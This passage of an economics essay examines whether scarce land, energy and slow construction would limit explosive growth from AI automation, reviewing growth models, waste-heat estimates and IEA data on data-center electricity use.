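| × 100 | 16.8 (84%) | 79 (5%) | 91 (0.5%) |
| × 1,000 | 19.6 (98%) | 708 (5%) | 906 (0.2%) |

*Output compared with the start, and the fixed factor's share of income in brackets.*

With an elasticity of 0.5, output can never exceed 20 times its starting level unless E rises, however many machines people build. In the long run, output grows only as fast as E, so if people get 2% more out of each acre or unit of energy every year, the economy grows by 2% a year. With an elasticity of 1, the fixed factor's share stays constant. Above 1, its share shrinks toward zero and the factor never caps output.

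All three columns start from the same 5%, so we can't tell from a small share today which case applies. The ceiling also depends heavily on the elasticity. At 0.66, the value Bouscasse and colleagues used for land and labor in England, output could grow about 335-fold.

In their survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), Trammell and Korinek accept that an elasticity below 1 would eventually stop growth. But they think this is unlikely to matter in the foreseeable future, because natural resources receive less than 5% of income and that share is not rising appreciably. The rare-earth metals in electronics also occur in low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, so with enough energy people could keep extracting them. They therefore assume an elasticity of 1. With a resource share of 5%, full automation would then raise long-run growth from 2% to roughly 27%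 a year.

Land's low share is only partly reassuring because economists have measured it while capital grew by a few percent a year. But capital has grown enormously since 1800, while land's share has fallen. Either people found good substitutes for land or they learned to use it much more efficiently. Both could happen again, but much faster change would be needed to keep up with explosive growth.

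### Wages and rents

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, examine who would gain if resources became scarce. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is their term for AI that can do every task people can.) In their model, machines take over tasks in order of difficulty, and they do each one as well as a person. Korinek and Suh then add a fixed factor, which could be minerals, land or energy, with an elasticity of 1. Once machines can do enough of the tasks, output is:

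Y = A·(K + L)^α · W^(1−α)

Each new machine has fewer resources to work with, so the return on capital falls. People keep investing until the return is just enough to cover wear and tear and compensate them for waiting for their money. Capital then stops growing, and so does output, because Korinek and Suh hold technology constant.

Workers eventually do badly in this model. At first they earn more than machines, because some tasks still need them and workers are scarce relative to machines. Without a fixed factor, wages could rise forever if enough hard tasks remained, because capital would keep growing while labor stayed scarce. But with a fixed factor, capital reaches a limit while automation continues, so the same machines are spread over more tasks. Eventually labor is no longer scarce, and a worker earns only what a machine earns for the same work. In a simulation where the fixed factor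 gets 10% of income, wages peak after about 10 years and labor stops being scarce after 25.

The owners of the fixed factor do much better, because they keep the same share of a larger output. If output rises tenfold, so does the rent on each acre or mine. Ricardo's landlords gained from population growth in much the same way.

Growth ends in this model partly because technology is held constant. Steady technological progress would bring growth back, as in Davidson's models. Wages would not recover, because investment would continue until the return on capital fell to the same minimum. Trammell and Korinek also find that wages stagnate in this case.

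But scarce resources lower wages only if machines are almost perfect substitutes for people. Trammell and Korinek show that if technology improves only machines, wages rise when α is greater than the ρ for capital and labor. With a resource share of 5%, wages rise if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is below 20. So scarce resources are more certain to raise rents than to lower wages.

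### How much room is left?

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, tried to estimate whether resources would run short before growth became explosive. They started from history. Since the agricultural era, the growth rate has risen by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly thirtyfold, and they count one new bottleneck in that time, slow population growth. They then asked how likely another bottleneck is before growth speeds up by one more order of magnitude:

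1 − 1/(1 + 1/1.5) = 40%

A single past event is very weak evidence. Davidson's figures show growth speeding up a hundredfold since 5000 BCE, and using them would lower the estimate to 33%. Keeping the original thirtyfold acceleration but counting scarce land as a second bottleneck would raise it to 64%.

Erdil and Besiroglu lowered their estimate after looking at land, energy and capital separately. Cities and other built-up areas cover 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometers of habitable land, and they estimate that energy use could grow about a thousandfold. They conclude that output could grow about a hundredfold even if it needed as much land and energy per unit as today. They judge it "unlikely" that such a bottleneck would prevent explosive growth, which on their scale means a 10% to 33% chance.

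They also conclude that these limits would still allow explosive growth if full automation took 20 years or less. But a hundredfold increase over 20 years averages only 26% a year, below their own threshold of 30%. The land figures allow only a 67-fold increase, which averages 23% a year, and reaching it would mean building over every farm and forest. At a steady 30% a year, the land would run out in 16 years.

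The conclusion may still hold after this correction, because growth would probably not be steady. Erdil and Besiroglu count growth as explosive if output exceeds its previous peak by 30% in a single year, and a 67-fold rise over two decades could easily include such a year. They also assumed no gains in efficiency. In *Explosive Growth from AI*, Epoch AI's summary of the paper, they add that people could use resources much more efficiently, especially if doing so made fast growth possible.

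### Running out of sunlight

There is more room for energy than Erdil and Besiroglu's thousandfold. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, put the sunlight that reaches Earth at 5.474 million exajoules a year and human energy use at 633 exajoules. Energy use could therefore grow about 8,600-fold before it equaled all of this sunlight. If it grows continuously at a rate r, the time this takes is:

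Years = ln(5,474,000/633)/r = 9.07/r

Gains in energy efficiency would let the economy grow for longer before it reached an energy limit. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay skeptical of explosive growth, cites average growth in world output of 3.5% a year. Energy use grew by 2.1% a year between 1964 and 2024, so efficiency improved by very roughly 1.4% a year, or 40% of the growth in output.

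| Output growth | No efficiency gains | Gains of 1.4% a year | Gains equal to 40% of output growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 302 years | 567 years | 504 years |
| 15% | 60 years | 67 years | 101 years |
| 30% | 30 years | 32 years | 50 years |

*Years until energy use equals all the sunlight reaching Earth.*

Efficiency gains at the past rate nearly double the time available at 3% growth, but add only two years at 30%. Faster research could speed up the gains, as the last column assumes. Under that assumption, 50 years of 30% growth would require more than 400 times as much output from each unit of energy, which may be possible for computing but seems much harder for steel or transport.

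Nobody could capture all of this sunlight. If 1% were the practical limit, an economy growing at 30% with no efficiency gains would reach it in 15 years, after expanding 86-fold.

Nuclear fusion could supply energy beyond what sunlight provides, but it would also add heat. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that if energy use grew 15% a year, waste heat would bring Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in about 67 years. The same physics implies that at 30% growth a year, waste heat alone would warm the planet by about 3°C in roughly 18 years, even without climate feedbacks.

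Nachtrieb and Smith's main estimates are close to those in the first column, although they round the times up to 333 years at 3% and 67 at 15%. They present 15% as the growth rate AI could bring about, but that is how fast electricity use by data centers has grown over the past five years, and data centers use a tiny part of the world's energy. If data centers' electricity use kept growing at 15% from its actual 2025 level, it would take about 100 years to equal all the sunlight reaching Earth. Nachtrieb and Smith also mention that higher electricity prices and more efficient hardware could slow AI's growth long before then.

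Exponential growth can quickly outrun even a vast energy supply. Capturing the Sun's entire output, about two billion times what reaches Earth, would allow only about 70 more years of growth at 30% a year.

### How fast can people build?

Growth could fall short of 30% long before the economy reached any of these ceilings, because power plants, mines and factories take time to build. Erdil and Besiroglu model this as a lag between the moment people save money and the moment it becomes working capital. If growth would be g without any lag, and the average lag is T years, then:

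Growth = [√(1 + 4gT) − 1]/(2T)

| Average lag | If growth would otherwise be 30% | If growth would otherwise be 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 24% | 42% |
| 3 years | 19% | 31% |
| 5 years | 16% | 26% |
| 10 years | 13% | 20% |

*Long-run growth with investment delays, calculated from Erdil and Besiroglu's model.*

Erdil and Besiroglu think a lag of a few years is most likely and that they can safely ignore it, since other parts of their estimate are more uncertain. Ignoring it seems hasty, because a three-year lag would cut annual growth from 30% to 19%. To reach 30% with the lag, an economy would need to be capable of growing about 60% a year without it. AI could shorten the lag by speeding up design and construction, but the model does not include this.

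Data centers already face such delays. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026) that data centers used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, up 17% in a year. That was about 1.7% of world consumption, which was 28,600 TWh according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). The agency expects data centers to use 950 TWh in 2030.

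Growing the world's electricity supply by 30% a year would require another 8,600 TWh in the first year. That is about ten times the increase in 2025 and nearly 18 times what all data centers used that year.

Gas turbines, transformers and advanced chips are all in short supply, and the IEA expects a shortage of one type of memory for AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027. Utilities can take years to provide transmission lines and grid connections, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*. Data center projects also face a lack of skilled workers and opposition from local residents, according to Martucci (2026) in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*.

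Most of these shortages are temporary, because people can build more turbines, chips and the factories that make them. Manufacturers are already responding. *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Patel, 2026) describes an Italian company re-entering the American market while its three larger rivals expand production. The IEA thinks bottlenecks make very fast growth in data centers less likely in the next few years, but it also thinks investment could push electricity use above its main projection after 2030.

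### Objections and replies

The historian Ian Morris, quoted in the essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, points out that even 3.5% annual growth would make the world economy about 30 times larger in a century. He argues that there are not enough resources "of the kind that we are currently using" for that, which does not rule out growth based on other kinds. English industry outgrew its woodland by switching to coal. Solar power is now expanding quickly, and in 2025 it contributed more to the growth of world energy supply than any other source for the first time, according to the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* (2026).

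The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, yet data centers' total electricity use keeps rising because people use AI more and for more demanding tasks. The agency also estimates that faster economic growth from AI would raise world energy demand by only 1% to 4% by 2035, because most of the growth would be in services. That estimate assumes much slower growth than explosive growth, which would probably involve building huge numbers of robots and factories.

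Resources are a minor part of the essay's case. Its main theoretical objection is that adding capital brings diminishing returns, so growth fades if the exponent on capital is even slightly below 1. But in Davidson's models, growth can still accelerate with a somewhat lower exponent if AI also does the research. The essay responds that returns to research may themselves fall toward zero. That could stop the acceleration, but the cause would be a shortage of ideas, which more land or energy would not fix.

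The essay is more convincing on institutions. Erdil and Besiroglu note that China's economy grew by around 10% a year for a sustained period and once by about 15%, so explosive growth would require only doubling that peak. The essay argues that China was catching up from a low base, and that existing institutions could not cope with 30% growth in a rich economy. Building at that pace would probably mean overriding many people's property rights. Erdil and Besiroglu expect the enormous gains from AI to overcome such resistance, at least in some countries. But local opposition is already delaying data centers when they use less than 2% of the world's electricity, and it could well grow as they take up more land and power.
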